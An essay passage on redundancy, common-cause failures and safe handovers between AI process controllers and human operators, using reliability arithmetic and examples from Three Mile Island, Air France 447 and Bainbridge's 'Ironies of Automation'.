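Sagan developed the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), an article about guards at nuclear sites. Besides failures with a shared cause, he warned that people may try less hard when they expect someone else to catch a mistake, and that owners may take more risks because they have extra protection. Reduced effort can make two inspectors less reliable than one. If one careful inspector misses 10% of faults, two equally careful inspectors working independently would miss only 1%. But if each relies on the other and misses 40%, together they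 miss 16%.

Extra trip devices help, but only up to a point. Suppose each device fails one in every 100 times it is needed, and 5% of those failures have a cause that disables every device at once. Suppose each device also trips falsely once every ten years.

| Arrangement | Failures per 10,000 times needed | False trips |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 100 | One every 10 years |
| Two devices, either can trip | About 6 | One every 5 years |
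| Three devices, any can trip | About 5 | One every 3.3 years |
| Three devices, two must agree | About 8 | Very rare, unless they share a cause |

The second device prevents most of the failures. If the third can trip the process alone, it adds almost no safety, because a shared cause can still make all three fail. It can, however, nearly eliminate false trips if two devices must agree. Reducing the shared cause would then improve safety more than adding a fourth device.

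Evidence from real accidents also supports independent layers, though it is less exact. At Three Mile Island, the containment building kept in most of the radioactive material after half the core had melted, and it did not depend on the operators understanding the accident. Comparisons of similar plants with and without an extra layer are hard to find, partly because hazardous plants are more likely to have one. A simple comparison of accident rates could therefore make the layers look harmful.

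Sagan and Perrow are right that each added device needs its own analysis, but their examples do not show that redundancy usually makes things worse. A simple device with its own sensor is likely to help. A second copy of the same AI model would help much less, because it would probably make the same mistakes. For this reason, Dietterich recommends combining different kinds of model. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes such a design, in which a reinforcement learning model calculates an exact setting and a separate probabilistic model calculates a reasonable range. The operator sees the exact setting only if it falls within that range. A faulty sensor could still mislead both models.

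### Making handovers safer

One remedy is a gradual handover. Liang and colleagues propose that a car predict how long its driver will need to take over and add a buffer of five or six seconds. Simulator results support this, but the researchers say it still needs testing on real roads. Plant operators can often get much more warning. For example, an AI controller that may run only while the flow is below 110% of normal could alert the operator at 105%, leaving time to study the process before taking over.

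The switch to a backup controller also needs to be smooth. If the AI has a valve at 55% and the backup's calculation starts at 40%, an immediate switch would jolt the process. Engineers can prevent this by having the backup start from the valve's current position and move gradually from there.

Regular manual operation keeps skills in use. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. At ENEOS, half an hour of manual control in each eight-hour shift would be about 6% of the time. If steam use returned to its old level during those periods, the saving would fall from 40% to 37.5%. That is a small loss, although manual control could also put product quality at risk. There is good evidence that practice preserves skill, but little evidence on how much practice is enough to prevent accidents.

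Another option is a fallback that keeps running instead of disconnecting. Before its autopilot disconnected, Air France 447 was flying level with its nose about 2.5 degrees up. A simple fallback that held that angle and engine power might have given the crew a minute to think, and by then the airspeed readings had returned. The five-second wait for solar inverters follows the same principle. But the grid lost large amounts of solar power again in 2024, so changing one setting did not fully solve the problem. An automatic shutdown is still the better choice where stopping is simple, cheap and safe, as it may be for a gas vessel.

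Staff can also rehearse running the plant without the AI. Dietterich says that high reliability organisations practise dealing with surprises by combining familiar actions in new ways. He repeats a report that the US Navy adopted such practices on its Aegis cruisers after one, the Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake. This shows that a large organisation can adopt such practices, but not how many accidents they prevent.

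Rehearsals have to resemble the real event. Both co-pilots of Air France 447 had practised with unreliable speeds in a simulator, but neither applied the procedure when the speeds became unreliable at night, at high altitude and without warning. Operators also cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

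Lisanne Bainbridge noted in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they so rarely have to intervene. If an AI controller hands control to its operators once every two years at a plant with five shift crews, each crew will face a real handover about once a decade.
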